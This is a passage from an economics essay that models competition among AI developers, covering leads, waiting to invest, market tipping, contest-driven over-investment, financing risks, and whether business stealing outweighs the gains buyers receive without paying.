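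Sometimes none of the four outcomes is stable, because in each one a developer would rather change its choice. Take a lead of 1 again, but with no new tasks and a cost of 8. The leader gains 8.5 from investing if the follower also invests and 7.1 if the follower doesn't, so it wants to invest only when the follower does. The follower gains 7.1 if the leader invests and 8.5 if the leader doesn't, so it wants to invest only when the leader doesn't. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the leader investing about 38% of the time and the follower about 62%. An outsider who saw either developer go one year without investing would therefore learn little about its plans.

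Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they used their estimates to model AI developers. They start from a market where each leading developer has a 27% share. A developer that moves ahead by 0.3 standard deviations of capability raises its share to 46%, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%. Because moving ahead gains 19 points and falling behind loses only 13, keeping level with rivals is never a developer's best choice. It does better to jump ahead, or to fall back and save the money. In their calculation, a developer 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, and one 0.3 ahead keeps pace with the frontier.

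The same paper also has a version in which developers improve in jumps. Two developers decide each month whether to release a new model, and a release brings a developer all the way up to the best that current research allows. The results depend on the cost of a release as a percentage of the two developers' combined annual revenue:

| Cost of a release | Releases per developer each year | Changes of leader each year |
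|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.8% | 4 to 6 | 8 to 12 |
| 1–3% | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |
| 4–6% | 1.2 to 1.5 | 2.4 to 3 |

The developers never release in the same month, and they take turns in the lead. Like the follower that could copy, the follower here doesn't give up, because the longer it waits, the further a release takes it, and the release costs no more. So a lead discourages the follower when catching up takes many small steps, but not when one release can close the whole gap. Which case applies to a particular developer depends on whether it has research good enough to release or has fallen behind in research too.

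### Established firms and newcomers

Economists first studied the extreme case of a lead, in which one firm has the whole market. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that such a firm has less to gain from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry, because the invention replaces profits the firm already earns. If a monopolist earns 100 and could earn 104 with a better product, the invention is worth only 4 to it. An outside inventor with no existing profits to lose could gain up to 104 from the same product. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the *replacement effect*.

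In Arrow's monopoly case, only the monopolist could invent, so it lost nothing by being slow. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose the monopolist earns 100, and a newcomer will enter the market if it gets the invention first. Price competition would then leave each firm with 30. The monopolist would lose 70 by letting the newcomer in, while the newcomer would gain only 30. The monopolist will therefore outspend the newcomer to get the invention, even if it never uses it.

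That result depends on competition lowering prices. Prices don't fall in the share formula, so two equal firms would earn 50 each. The monopolist would lose exactly as much as the newcomer gained, so neither would be willing to outspend the other.

This argument also relies on the invention going to whoever spends the most. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied with a model in which research success is uncertain. In that model, the established firm invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time. Under uncertainty, spending more also ends the established firm's existing profits sooner. The challenger has no existing profits and so no reason to delay, which brings back the replacement effect.

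The two assumptions matter just as much when both firms are still working on an invention. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) contrasts two kinds of earlier model. In one, past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of success today, so nobody can pull ahead and everyone competes hard until someone succeeds. In the other, the result of research is certain, and even a tiny advantage lets the leading firm shut its rival out. AI development is somewhere between the two, because past research clearly helps a developer but no one can be sure what a training run will produce.

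Evidence from the hard disk drive industry favours the replacement effect. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) used data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to separate three influences on when firms adopted a new generation of drives: the fear of replacing their own products, the wish to get in before rivals, and differences in cost. A 2013 draft of the study found that established firms had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to move first, but were still reluctant to innovate. The fear of replacing their own products explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between them and the newcomers.

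The effect is probably weaker in AI. Zhang and colleagues find that an ageing model loses most of its revenue share to rivals' newer models, and much less to its developer's next model. A developer that delayed a new model to protect sales of the old one would therefore lose most of those sales anyway. Hard disk makers may have been able to expect their old products to keep selling for longer.

### The value of waiting

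The analysis so far assumes that a developer invests whenever a project is worth more than its cost. But the developer may do better to wait, because it can't get its money back if the project later turns out to be worth less.

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 12 today, so investing now earns 2. Next year it will be worth either 18 or 6, with equal chances. A developer that waits can choose to invest only if the value rises to 18, which earns 8 half the time. If we ignore interest, waiting earns 4 on average, twice as much as investing now.

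If a rival has a 25% chance of taking the project first, waiting is worth 3, and the developer should still wait. If the chance is more than 50%, waiting is worth less than 2, and the developer should invest immediately.

When a project's value changes continuously, economists use a standard formula for how long to wait. It needs the volatility of the value, the interest rate and the payout rate, which is the income a developer misses each year by waiting, as a fraction of the project's value. If the interest and payout rates are equal, a developer with no rivals should invest once the project is worth this multiple of its cost:

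multiple = b / (b − 1), where b = ½ + √(¼ + 2 × interest rate / volatility²)

When both rates are 0.04 and volatility is 0.2, meaning that the value typically moves by about 20% in a year, b and the multiple are both 2. The developer therefore waits until the project is worth twice its cost. The multiple would be 1.4 at a volatility of 0.1 and 3.7 at 0.4.

In our example, two equal developers each gain about 12 from a project that costs 10, or only 1.2 times the cost. If that gain were as uncertain as the value in the formula, a developer that wasn't worried about a rival getting there first would wait to invest.

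How far does a rival push this multiple down? Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, answers this for two players that can each deploy a powerful AI system first. The winner pays the cost and takes most of the prize, while the loser pays nothing and gets what is left. Each player moves as soon as winning is worth more than losing, which happens when the prize reaches:

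cost / ((1 − 2 × loser's share) × chance of success)

If the loser gets nothing and success is certain, this equals the cost, so the multiple is 1 and waiting no longer has any value.

If the loser gets part of the prize, waiting keeps some of its value. When the loser gets a quarter, the winner invests once its own three quarters are worth 1.5 times the cost. When the loser gets a third, the winner invests only once its two thirds are worth twice the cost. A developer with no rivals waits for the same multiple, so fear of losing no longer makes anyone invest earlier.

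Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, because the paper is about a race to build AI that can do all human intellectual work, in which a failure would also harm both sides. That assumption is too strong for ordinary model releases. In our example with a leader, the follower had 27% of the market. If the loser got that share, the winner would wait until its part was worth about 1.6 times the cost, so competition would shorten the wait but not eliminate it.

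Strong uncertainty can even make both sides wait. Tan describes a 2002 model by Helen Weeds in which rival firms all hold back because investing too early is so risky. If one firm does invest, the others can no longer safely wait. A long period of restraint is therefore weak evidence that the firms would be willing to hold back for good.

### When a race continues and when it stops

A project can be profitable for a developer even if it makes no new tasks feasible. If such a project costs 9 and would raise the revenue of either of two equal developers by 9.9, whether or not the other invested, both would invest. Their gains would cancel out, leaving each with 41 instead of 50. The 18 they spent would have gone entirely to competing for existing work, though buyers might still find both models a little more pleasant to use.

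A race like this ends when the available improvements are too small to move enough revenue to cover their cost. If the step in appeal fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the project would move only 5.0 of revenue, and neither developer would pay 9 for it. *The Task Frontier Race* proves more generally that investment eventually stops if steps keep shrinking while every project has some minimum cost.

*The Power Game* reaches the opposite conclusion for equal developers, because in its model a project has no minimum cost. Halving the size of a step halves the benefit but cuts the cost to a quarter, so the benefit of a small enough step always exceeds its cost. If neither developer is investing, at least one will want to start.

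Which assumption is better depends on the kind of project. A developer can't get a slightly better model by paying for a thousandth of a leading training run, but it can release several versions built on the same trained model, each costing much less than the original run. Developers could therefore stop doing large training runs and still compete through small updates.

A lead can also interrupt a race. Suppose that followers learn enough from the leader to close 30% of the gap each year, and that only the leader invests. Its lead next year will be:

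next lead = 0.7 × current lead + 0.4

Starting from 1, the lead grows to 1.1 and then to 1.17. By then the leader has so much of the market that another step would bring in only 9.8, which is less than the cost of 10. It stops investing, and the lead shrinks to 0.82. At that point the project pays again, and the leader starts investing once more. The race comes in bursts, and a pause by the leader doesn't mean that it is over. (This leaves out the new tasks each project adds, which would make the leader's pauses shorter.)

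Developers of paid models might not be able to stop improving them even if they all wanted to. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if they all stopped, each would still lose about 41% of its market share in a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the estimate assumes that open-weight models would keep improving at the frontier's past pace. That seems doubtful if their makers learn partly by copying the paid models, since they would have nothing new to copy.

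What ordinary users notice is also a poor guide to the state of the race. *The Power Game* explains that households may lose interest in better models long before businesses do, because households mostly give AI a fixed set of everyday tasks, while businesses can choose longer ones as models become more reliable. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its successor 99.9%. On a ten-step household task, the chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, which leaves little room for further improvement. A business could use the same improvement to move from 100-step tasks to 1,000-step tasks without failing more often. The next tenfold cut in errors would be almost invisible to the household, but would again let the business attempt tasks ten times as long.

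### When usage improves the model

A developer can train on its buyers' corrections, so a larger market share can lead to a better model, which wins more share. If this effect is strong enough, two equal developers will not stay equal, because any small lead will grow by itself. Economists call this *tipping*.

Followers also catch up, so tipping requires usage to add to a lead faster than catching up removes it. In *The Task Frontier Race*, the lead changes as follows:

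next lead = (1 − catch-up rate) × current lead + usage effect × difference in market shares

The usage effect is how much appeal a developer would gain next year from serving the whole market this year. Near an even split, a small lead grows if:

usage effect > 2 × catch-up rate / switching sensitivity

Switching sensitivity measures how strongly buyers respond to a lead, and is 1 in our examples. If followers close 30% of the gap each year, the usage effect has to be above 0.6 for a small lead to grow. For example, a developer with a lead of 0.4 has about 60% of the market. That lead shrinks to 0.36 in the next year if the usage effect is 0.4, but grows to 0.44 if the usage effect is 0.8. In the second case, the lead eventually settles at about 2.1, which gives the leader 89% of the market, because the follower closes more ground when the gap is larger.

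Under this formula, easier switching makes it easier for the market to tip, although it is usually seen as a protection against dominance. When buyers switch more readily, more of them, and more data, go to whichever developer is slightly ahead. If buyers became twice as responsive, a usage effect of only 0.3 would be enough to tip the market.

Whether tipping benefits anyone else depends on what the developer learns from the corrections. *The Task Frontier Race* calls it productive tipping if they help the model do new tasks worth more than the learning costs. If they only make the model more appealing, perhaps by teaching it how its customers like their reports laid out, the paper calls it pure lock-in. There are four possible combinations:

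| | Learning is worth its cost in new tasks | Learning is not worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead grows | Productive tipping | Pure lock-in |
| A small lead shrinks | Useful learning without dominance | No lasting effect |

A regulator who looked only at market shares could not tell productive tipping from pure lock-in. Forcing a leader to share its usage data would do little harm under pure lock-in. Under productive tipping, it could weaken the leader's incentive to collect data that makes new tasks feasible, although it would also let others learn from that data.

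Coding is a good candidate for productive learning because tests show when a program fails, and the programmer's fix shows what the model should have done. A mistake in a medical dosage may go unnoticed for a long time, and privacy law may keep the developer from training on the record. *The Task Frontier Race* therefore predicts that usage data will matter less in fragile tasks where failures are hidden, are catastrophic or cannot legally be used for learning. It also predicts that tipping is most likely in tasks that are both long and unforgiving, which is hard to reconcile with the first prediction. Both can hold only where mistakes are costly but easy to see, as when a failed component shuts down a production line.

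There is little sign of tipping so far. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 releases that moved a developer up relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was about half a standard deviation of capability at first, a third after six months and a fifth after a year. These developers presumably attracted more usage in the meantime, but not enough to preserve the gain. The rate of decline is uncertain, and it is estimated from benchmark scores, which would not reflect any learning that makes a model more useful to its existing customers without raising its scores. That kind of learning is also the most likely to produce pure lock-in.

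## The case that competition makes developers invest too much

When the two equal developers in the earlier example both invested, the project returned 11.9 to each for a cost of 10. These returns total 23.8, but the developers' combined revenue rose by only 4. The other 19.8 was revenue that each developer kept the other from taking.

Those who think developers invest too much start from this gap between the sum of the private returns and what the industry creates. Even if every forecast is accurate and every project is worth its cost to the firm that pays for it, the industry as a whole can spend more than it gets back. An investor who owned both developers would cancel both projects, but an owner of only one would want its project to go ahead.

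### A contest for a prize

Economists model this problem as a *contest*, in which each firm's share of a prize depends on how much it spends relative to its rivals. In the simplest version, a firm that does a third of the spending gets a third of the prize.

Suppose three equal firms compete for a fixed prize of 90. (The numbers in this and the later examples are invented.) Each firm spends 20 and receives 30, for a profit of 10. If all three cut their spending to 10, they would still receive 30 each, and their profits would double to 20. But one of them could then spend 11 and raise its own profit to 20.9, so the lower level would not last. With N equal firms, the total comes to:

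total spending = prize × (N − 1) / N

Two firms together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two thirds and ten spend 90%. All of this spending is wasted because it doesn't make the prize any larger.

AI investment also makes new tasks feasible, so a fixed prize overstates the problem. Let the prize grow in proportion to total spending raised to the power e, where e is between 0 and 1. If e is 0.5, for example, the firms have to spend four times as much to double the prize. The industry does best if spending stops when one more unit adds exactly one unit to the prize, which happens when:

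(prize / total spending) × e = 1

An individual firm also gains a larger share of the prize when it spends more, so it keeps going until:

(prize / total spending) × (N − 1 + e) / N = 1

Solving the two conditions for total spending and dividing one result by the other gives:

actual spending / best spending = [(N − 1 + e) / (N × e)]^(1 / (1 − e))

If e is 0.5 and the prize is 20 times the square root of total spending, the results are:

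| Firms | Total spending | Prize | Left after spending | Multiple of best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 278 | 333 | 56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 361 | 380 | 19 | 3.6 |

A single firm spends the best amount because it has no rivals to take revenue from. Three competing firms together spend about 2.8 times as much. If one of them then spends 1 more, its revenue rises by 1, with 0.2 coming from its part of the growth in the prize and 0.8 from its larger share. The prize grows by only 0.6, less than the 1 spent.

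These multiples depend on the assumption that a firm that doubles its spending also doubles its share relative to each rival's. Share may respond less than that. Let r be the percentage by which this ratio rises when a firm spends 1% more, so that r was 1 in the table. For other values, r × (N − 1) replaces N − 1 in the formula. With three firms and e still at 0.5, the multiple changes as follows:

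| r | Multiple of best level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 |

Firms in this contest invest too much only if r is greater than e, meaning that spending shifts share between firms more readily than it enlarges the prize. If r is smaller than e, they invest too little, because each firm pays the whole cost of its project while its rivals get part of the increase in the prize. Competition alone therefore doesn't show that developers over-invest, which also requires evidence that r is greater than e.

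### An estimate for the AI industry

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) applies a richer contest model to AI. It is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In the model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions and fund their investment partly with debt and stakes in one another. The model's parameters are based on data from company accounts and disclosed deals.

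Under what the paper calls a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level. The multiple rises to about three where demand is less elastic, because a lower price then brings in fewer extra sales and more of the return on new capacity has to come from rivals. Similarly, in the simple contest with three firms and r at 1, the multiple rises from 2.3 to 3.8 when e falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

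The simple contest is an illustration, not the BIS model. When r is 1 and there are at least two firms, its multiple is at least 1.6 for any value of e. Something in the BIS baseline must therefore restrain firms more than the simple contest does.

Total spending also depends on the number of prizes. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 analysis by Derek Clark and Christian Riis of contests with several prizes. If our three firms compete for a first prize of 60 and a second prize of 30, their method gives total spending of 45, compared with 60 if the winner took the whole 90. A market with room for several successful developers would therefore have less wasteful spending than one in which almost everything goes to the leader.

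The BIS is tentative about whether AI firms are in a winner-take-most contest. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes the race as possibly driven in part by a perception that only a few firms will dominate. In a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026), Rungcharoenkitkul says the warning applies only to the extent that "contest motives also shape investment decisions", and grants that potential demand for AI is vast and could justify a large expansion in computing. The figure of 1.5 is therefore an estimate of how much firms would over-invest if they were in this kind of contest, not evidence that they are in one.

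The definition of efficiency matters just as much. The summary of *The AI investment race* compares investment with the "social returns from the technology", which could include benefits to buyers. The annual report uses the same author's contest model to track a narrower measure, revenue minus capital spending and debt service, which leaves out buyers' surplus. If the 1.5 estimate also uses that measure, it shows that firms invest more than is best for them as a group, and the best level for everyone could be higher than the best level for firms.

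Even a large excess can do limited damage. In the simple contest with e at 0.5, the industry has 100 left after costs at the best level of spending, 95 if it spends 1.5 times as much, and 46 if it spends three times as much. The first units beyond the best level cost only slightly more than they bring in, so the loss starts small but grows quickly. Mankiw and Whinston's result for market entry follows the same pattern. If the BIS baseline is right, wasted investment may be a modest problem by itself, and a bust would be the greater danger.

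### How much money is involved

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. The BIS annual report similarly forecasts that the five largest cloud companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026.

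If the multiple of 1.5 applied to all of this money, about a third of it, or $380 billion, would be excess. This is only a rough guide, because much of the new capacity will run existing models for customers rather than train better ones, and some companies that build data centres rent them to developers instead of competing to build the best models.

Large spending can also be a sign that firms expect large profits. Wachter and Wachter choose the size of a possible AI productivity boom so that their model matches the investment forecasters project through 2027, and they warn that the firms risk bankruptcy if expected profits don't grow to match. But firms competing for market share would spend more than the boom alone justified, because each would also expect to take revenue from the others. An estimate of the boom based on their spending would therefore be too high.

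The BIS is also concerned because of how earlier investment booms ended. Its annual report compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify and ended in a recession. Relative to its starting level, AI investment is on track to outgrow all of them after only three years, according to PYMNTS.

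These comparisons are weaker evidence for business stealing than they may seem. The list contains only booms that ended badly, so it can't show how often booms do. Over-optimistic investors can also cause a crash even if no firm takes revenue from another. The contest model predicts too much investment even when everyone forecasts correctly, so neither an AI crash nor steady growth would prove whether the model was right.

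### How a race becomes fragile

Over-investment leaves firms with a smaller margin if the prize is less than they expected. In the simple contest, three firms spend a total of 278 because they expect a prize of 333. If the prize turns out to be half as large, they lose a total of 111. If they had spent the best level, 100, they would have expected a prize of 200, and half of that would still have covered their spending.

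The BIS annual report runs a similar test, in which AI's productivity comes in 50% lower and investors withdraw part of their financing. The more the firms have committed, the lower the sector's surplus, and it can become negative.

Early commitment makes overinvestment worse. A firm that orders chips and signs electricity contracts before it knows how much buyers will pay gives up the option to wait, but the head start may win it a larger share of the market. The BIS also expects shortages of electricity and chips to encourage firms to sign long contracts for future capacity, which they will have to pay for even if demand falls short.

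Debt then determines who bears the loss. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from funding AI investment with cash flows to funding it with debt. Suppose a firm buys chips for 100, 60 of it borrowed. If business is poor and the chips sell for 70, the firm can repay its lender and keep 10. But the most likely buyers for specialised chips are other AI firms, which may be short of money for the same reason. If several firms have to sell at once and the price falls to 40, the lender loses 20. The lower price also makes other firms' chips worth less as security for their loans, which can force more sales. Economists call this a *fire sale*, and in the BIS working paper the losses from it grow with debt.

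Debt can also encourage firms to take on bad projects. Suppose a project costs 10 and is equally likely to return 16 or 2. It returns 9 on average, so a firm using its own money would turn it down. But if the firm borrowed the whole 10 at no interest, and the lender could claim only what the project returned, the firm would keep 6 if the project succeeded and lose nothing if it failed. A well-informed lender would refuse the loan. The BIS warns, however, that firms disclose the terms of many AI financing deals poorly, so lenders may not know how much risk they are taking.

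In *circular financing*, a cloud company or chip maker buys a stake in a developer, and the developer commits to buying computing or chips from it, so the firms depend on each other financially. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes one such cycle. The cloud company invests at a valuation it declares, and the developer spends the money on that company's computing. The rising cost of training then helps to justify a higher valuation in the next round.

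Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company 6 to provide. The cloud company reports revenue of 10 and a profit of 4, and still owns a stake it values at 10. No outside buyer has paid anything yet. If the developer's sales later disappoint, the cloud company loses a customer and the value of its stake at the same time. The BIS working paper finds that one firm's failure can spread to others through these links, especially when the network is concentrated.

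Circular financing isn't always reckless. A developer doesn't have to repay a shareholder as it would a lender, and a supplier may understand the developer's business better than a bank does. Circular financing is most dangerous when investors mistake the supplier's revenue for evidence that final buyers want the product.

Some of what the money bought would remain useful after a bust. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls the build-out a "productive bubble". Other firms could use the data centres and power connections after the original investors had lost their money, much as trains kept running on the track that railway investors had paid for. The AI chips would be less useful to later owners, because they become outdated much faster than railway track.

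### Catching up with the leader

A developer can also make money from a model that is worse than its rival's at everything. Suppose a leader's model can do tasks worth 100 and a follower's can do 80 of those. The leader has an appeal lead of 1. For a cost of 15, the follower can raise the value of the tasks its model can do to 90 and cut the leader's advantage to 0.2. Under the logit rule, the result is:

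| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's market share | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| Follower's revenue | 21.5 | 40.5 |
| Leader's revenue | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| Combined revenue | 94.6 | 95.5 |

The follower gains 19.0 and makes a profit of 4. But the best available model is no better than before, and the developers' combined revenue rises by only 0.9. The payoff formula would give the follower 4.5 for new tasks, because its model can now do 10 more tasks and it has 45% of the market, but those tasks are new only to the follower. Adding up what the whole industry creates requires comparing each model with the best one already available. Otherwise, the same progress is counted again every time a follower catches up.

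Price competition can make catching up worth its cost to society, even when it looks wasteful. In a separate hypothetical market, 100 buyers each pay 1.00 for a service that costs 0.10 to provide. A follower spends 15 to catch up, and competition lowers the price to 0.70. The 30 that existing buyers save is only a transfer from the sellers, but the lower price also attracts 40 new buyers, who value the service at 0.85 on average. After the cost of serving them, each new buyer adds 0.75, for a total gain of 30, twice what the follower spent. With only 10 new buyers, the gain would be 7.5, which is less than the follower spent. The project needs 20 new buyers for society to break even.

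AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) attributes the 2025 collapse in the price of top-quality AI to close rivalry, particularly between the United States and China. This fits the earlier example in which a clear lead reduced investment, so a follower that catches up may also push the leader to keep improving. But the short article relies on a pattern economists found in data on UK firms, and it doesn't separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of cheaper computing or better research.

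A second supplier also gives buyers *resilience*, because they can switch to it if the leader's service fails or the leader withdraws it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the leader's model becomes unavailable for the whole year. A fallback that can do tasks worth 80 is then worth about 4 a year, compared with having no fallback. Improving it from 80 to 90 adds only 0.5, so resilience is a weak reason to pay 15 to bring the second supplier closer to the leader, though it is a strong reason to have one.

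Wider access can matter more. A hospital that can't legally send patient records to an outside company can't use a leading model on those records if the model runs only on its developer's computers. If a follower catches up and releases an open-weight model that the hospital can run itself, the hospital can do tasks with AI that it couldn't do before. For buyers like this, the follower's work is frontier creation, even though the leader's model could already do the same tasks elsewhere.

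These benefits shrink as more developers catch up. The first close rival may cut prices sharply and give buyers a fallback, but a fifth usually adds little to either benefit. It could still take enough revenue from the others to pay for its model.

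## The case that developers still invest too little

The argument that developers over-invest compares their spending with the revenue they create as a group, which leaves out most of what buyers gain. When a developer improves its model, only a few of its rivals' customers switch, but everyone who already uses the model benefits. If existing customers gain more than rivals lose, the developer has too little reason to invest, even though part of its return is revenue taken from those rivals.

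Zhang and colleagues quantify this comparison using market shares from OpenRouter. They find that when one developer makes a small improvement to its model, business stealing is about three quarters as large as the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it.

### What rivals lose and what buyers gain

Suppose 10,000 companies use AI. Three developers have 2,700 customers each. The other 1,900 companies use the *outside option*, meaning whatever buyers use instead of the leading paid models, chiefly free and open-weight models. A paying customer pays $1,000 a year and costs $267 to serve, so a developer makes $733 on each one. (The customers and prices are invented, but the market shares of 27% and 19% are the ones in the paper.)

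One developer improves its model slightly and wins 54 customers. Under the logit rule, these customers come from each alternative in proportion to its market share. The two rivals have 54% of the market and the outside option has 19%, so 40 of the new customers come from rivals and 14 from the outside option. The rivals lose 40 × $733, or about $29,300, in profit a year. Nobody loses profit on the other 14, because the economic model assumes suppliers of the outside option charge no more than their costs.

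Meanwhile, the developer's 2,700 existing customers have a better model at the same price. We can work out what this is worth to them from how the developer sets its price. It could also have won those 54 customers with a small price cut. If its price was already the most profitable one, the cut would have cost it as much on existing customers as it earned on new ones, which is 54 × $733, or about $39,600. The improvement attracts as many customers as the price cut would, so the model treats the two as equally valuable to existing customers. They gain $39,600 in total, or about $15 each. (The 54 who switched were almost indifferent beforehand, so their own gain is negligible.)

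Business stealing is therefore 0.74 of the buyers' uncollected gain, the same as the fraction of new customers who came from rivals (40 out of 54).

### The general formula

Proposition 4.4 of the paper states this as a formula for developers of equal size. For each unit of improvement in a developer's model, the two effects are:

business stealing = share sensitivity × own share × rivals' combined profit

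uncollected buyers' surplus = share sensitivity × own revenue / price sensitivity

Share sensitivity measures how strongly buyers respond to a more capable model, and price sensitivity measures how strongly they respond to a lower price. In the first formula, every rival loses the same fraction of its customers, equal to share sensitivity times the improving developer's market share. The second formula converts the improvement into the price cut that would attract as many buyers, then applies that cut to existing customers' total spending.

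The ratio of the two effects does not depend on share sensitivity. If buyers responded twice as strongly to capability, an improvement would draw twice as many of them from rivals. It would also be worth twice as much to buyers relative to price, so existing customers would gain twice as much.

If all the developers have the same price and margin, their profits are proportional to their market shares, which leaves:

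ratio = price sensitivity × margin × rivals' combined share

The most profitable margin for a developer is 1 / (price sensitivity × (1 − own share)). It is the same for every developer only if they are equally large. In that case, substituting it removes price sensitivity as well:

ratio = (1 − outside share − own share) / (1 − own share)

With the paper's shares, this is (1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 0.54 / 0.73, which is 0.74.

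The developer also earns more from its existing customers, because the model assumes that they use a better model more. If they use it 1% more in our example, the full account is:

| Yearly effect of the improvement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Developer's profit on new customers | +$39,600 |
| Developer's profit on extra use by existing customers | +$19,800 |
| Rivals' lost profit | −$29,300 |
| Buyers' uncollected gain | +$39,600 |
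| Total for everyone | +$69,700 |

The developer gains $59,400 from the improvement. A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would value it at $69,700, which is 17% more, the gap that Zhang and colleagues report. A project that cost slightly more than the developer's own gain could therefore be worth doing and still not go ahead.

The cancellation conflicts with the contest model, in which firms spend more when market share responds more strongly to spending, but nobody benefits from the stronger response. Under the logit rule, buyers switch because they gain, so a strong response is also evidence of a large benefit. This inference fails if buyers switch because of publicity or a test score that has little to do with their own work.

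### Why the outside option matters so much

When developers are equally large and somebody uses the outside option, the assumptions about demand and pricing guarantee that the ratio is below one, and the data only determine how far below. If the suppliers of the outside option also made $733 per customer, the rivals' loss would include all 54 customers and the ratio would be exactly one.

In the OpenRouter data, the outside option includes free access, many small models, and models that the researchers couldn't match to test scores. Some suppliers of these probably make a profit, which would raise the ratio. But the data cover only companies that already use AI. Developers could also win companies that don't use it yet, without taking them from a rival, which would lower the ratio. If half of all potential buyers used either nothing or the outside option, and three developers split the rest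 equally, the ratio would be 0.40.

When the outside option shrinks, the ratio rises, because more of a developer's new customers have to come from rivals. Zhang and colleagues calculate it for two periods and for a hypothetical case in which open-weight models catch up:

| | Outside share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Up to May 2025 | 27% | 0.64 |
| After May 2025 | 15% | 0.79 |
| Open-weight models catch up | 39% | 0.51 |

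The third row uses 0.36 standard deviations of capability, the amount by which open-weight models closed the gap with the frontier during the study. Better open-weight models therefore strengthen the case that developers invest too little, although they also take revenue that developers might otherwise have invested.

More competitors would raise the ratio only slightly. With the outside share at 19%, the ratio would be 0.79 for ten equal developers and could not exceed 0.81 for any number of them.

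The answer changes more when developers differ in size. Suppose a leader has 45% of the market, two followers have 18% each and the outside option has 19%. Under the paper's pricing rule, a bigger developer has a higher margin, so it loses more profit with each customer who leaves. The ratio for one developer is then the sum of share / (1 − share) across its rivals, which is 0.44 for the leader and 1.04 for each follower. By this measure, the leader invests too little, while each follower has slightly too much reason to invest.

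The follower's figure depends on the leader earning a 97% margin if price sensitivity is 1.87, one of the paper's higher estimates. If the leader's margin were 90%, the follower's ratio would be 0.98. Still, this kind of inequality is realistic, since Anthropic's share of paid revenue in the OpenRouter data has moved between a third and two thirds.

The logit rule may also understate how many customers come from rivals. If the leading models compete mainly with one another, perhaps 49 of the 54 new customers, rather than 40, would come from rivals, a ratio of 0.91. Zhang and colleagues checked this within individual applications and found that a new model took usage about equally from close and distant competitors. Their estimate has a wide margin of error, so the leading models could still be closer substitutes than the rule implies.

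### What if prices are not the most profitable ones?

A developer may charge less than the most profitable price to gain customers, or more if competition is weak. The ratio then depends on price sensitivity and the margin, which are both uncertain. The paper tries several estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Price sensitivity | Ratio at a 40% margin | Ratio at an 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
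| Shares of cheap and expensive models | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Developers' own price changes | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Margins, if prices are the most profitable | 1.87 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| How prices rise with capability (highest estimate) | 2.05 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, always below one. At a margin of 80%, price sensitivity would have to be above 2.3 for business stealing to outweigh the gain to buyers that developers don't capture.

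The low end of the range is the least believable. An ideal study would change prices at random and measure how buyers responded, but none exists. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of two cheap models in January 2025 as a substitute, but other developers barely changed their posted prices in response. The method also gave similar results in all other eight-week periods, so it was only measuring the usual differences between cheap and expensive models.

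Those differences can mislead because an expensive model may be better in ways that tests don't measure, so buyers who pay more for it look less sensitive to price than they are. A sensitivity of 0.69 would also mean that developers could increase their profits just by raising prices, which is hard to reconcile with the pricing rule behind the 0.74. The true sensitivity is therefore probably higher, which would bring business stealing closer to the buyers' gain.

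The estimate from developers' own price changes is closer to an experiment, but it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49, and market shares were already moving before the prices changed. The 1.87 estimate isn't an independent check, because it assumes that developers charge the most profitable price.

Margins are uncertain too. The paper estimates them from 43 open-weight models by comparing the developer's price with that of the cheapest other company running the same model. The median margin is 73%, but it varies by developer, from zero for Cohere to 83% for Alibaba. The method can't estimate margins on closed models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If price sensitivity is 2.05 and those margins are above 90%, business stealing would be the larger effect.

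### When rivals respond

The formula holds rivals' plans fixed. In practice, a developer's improvement may discourage its rivals from investing, and buyers would then lose the improvements those rivals would have made. The release game described earlier allows for such responses.

Zhang and colleagues compare the competing developers with a cartel that maximises their joint profit and with a planner who also counts buyers' surplus. The planner's choice depends on price sensitivity, so the table gives it for both a high and a low estimate:

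| Cost of a release (% of combined annual revenue) | Cartel | Competing developers | Planner (1.87) | Planner (0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4 |

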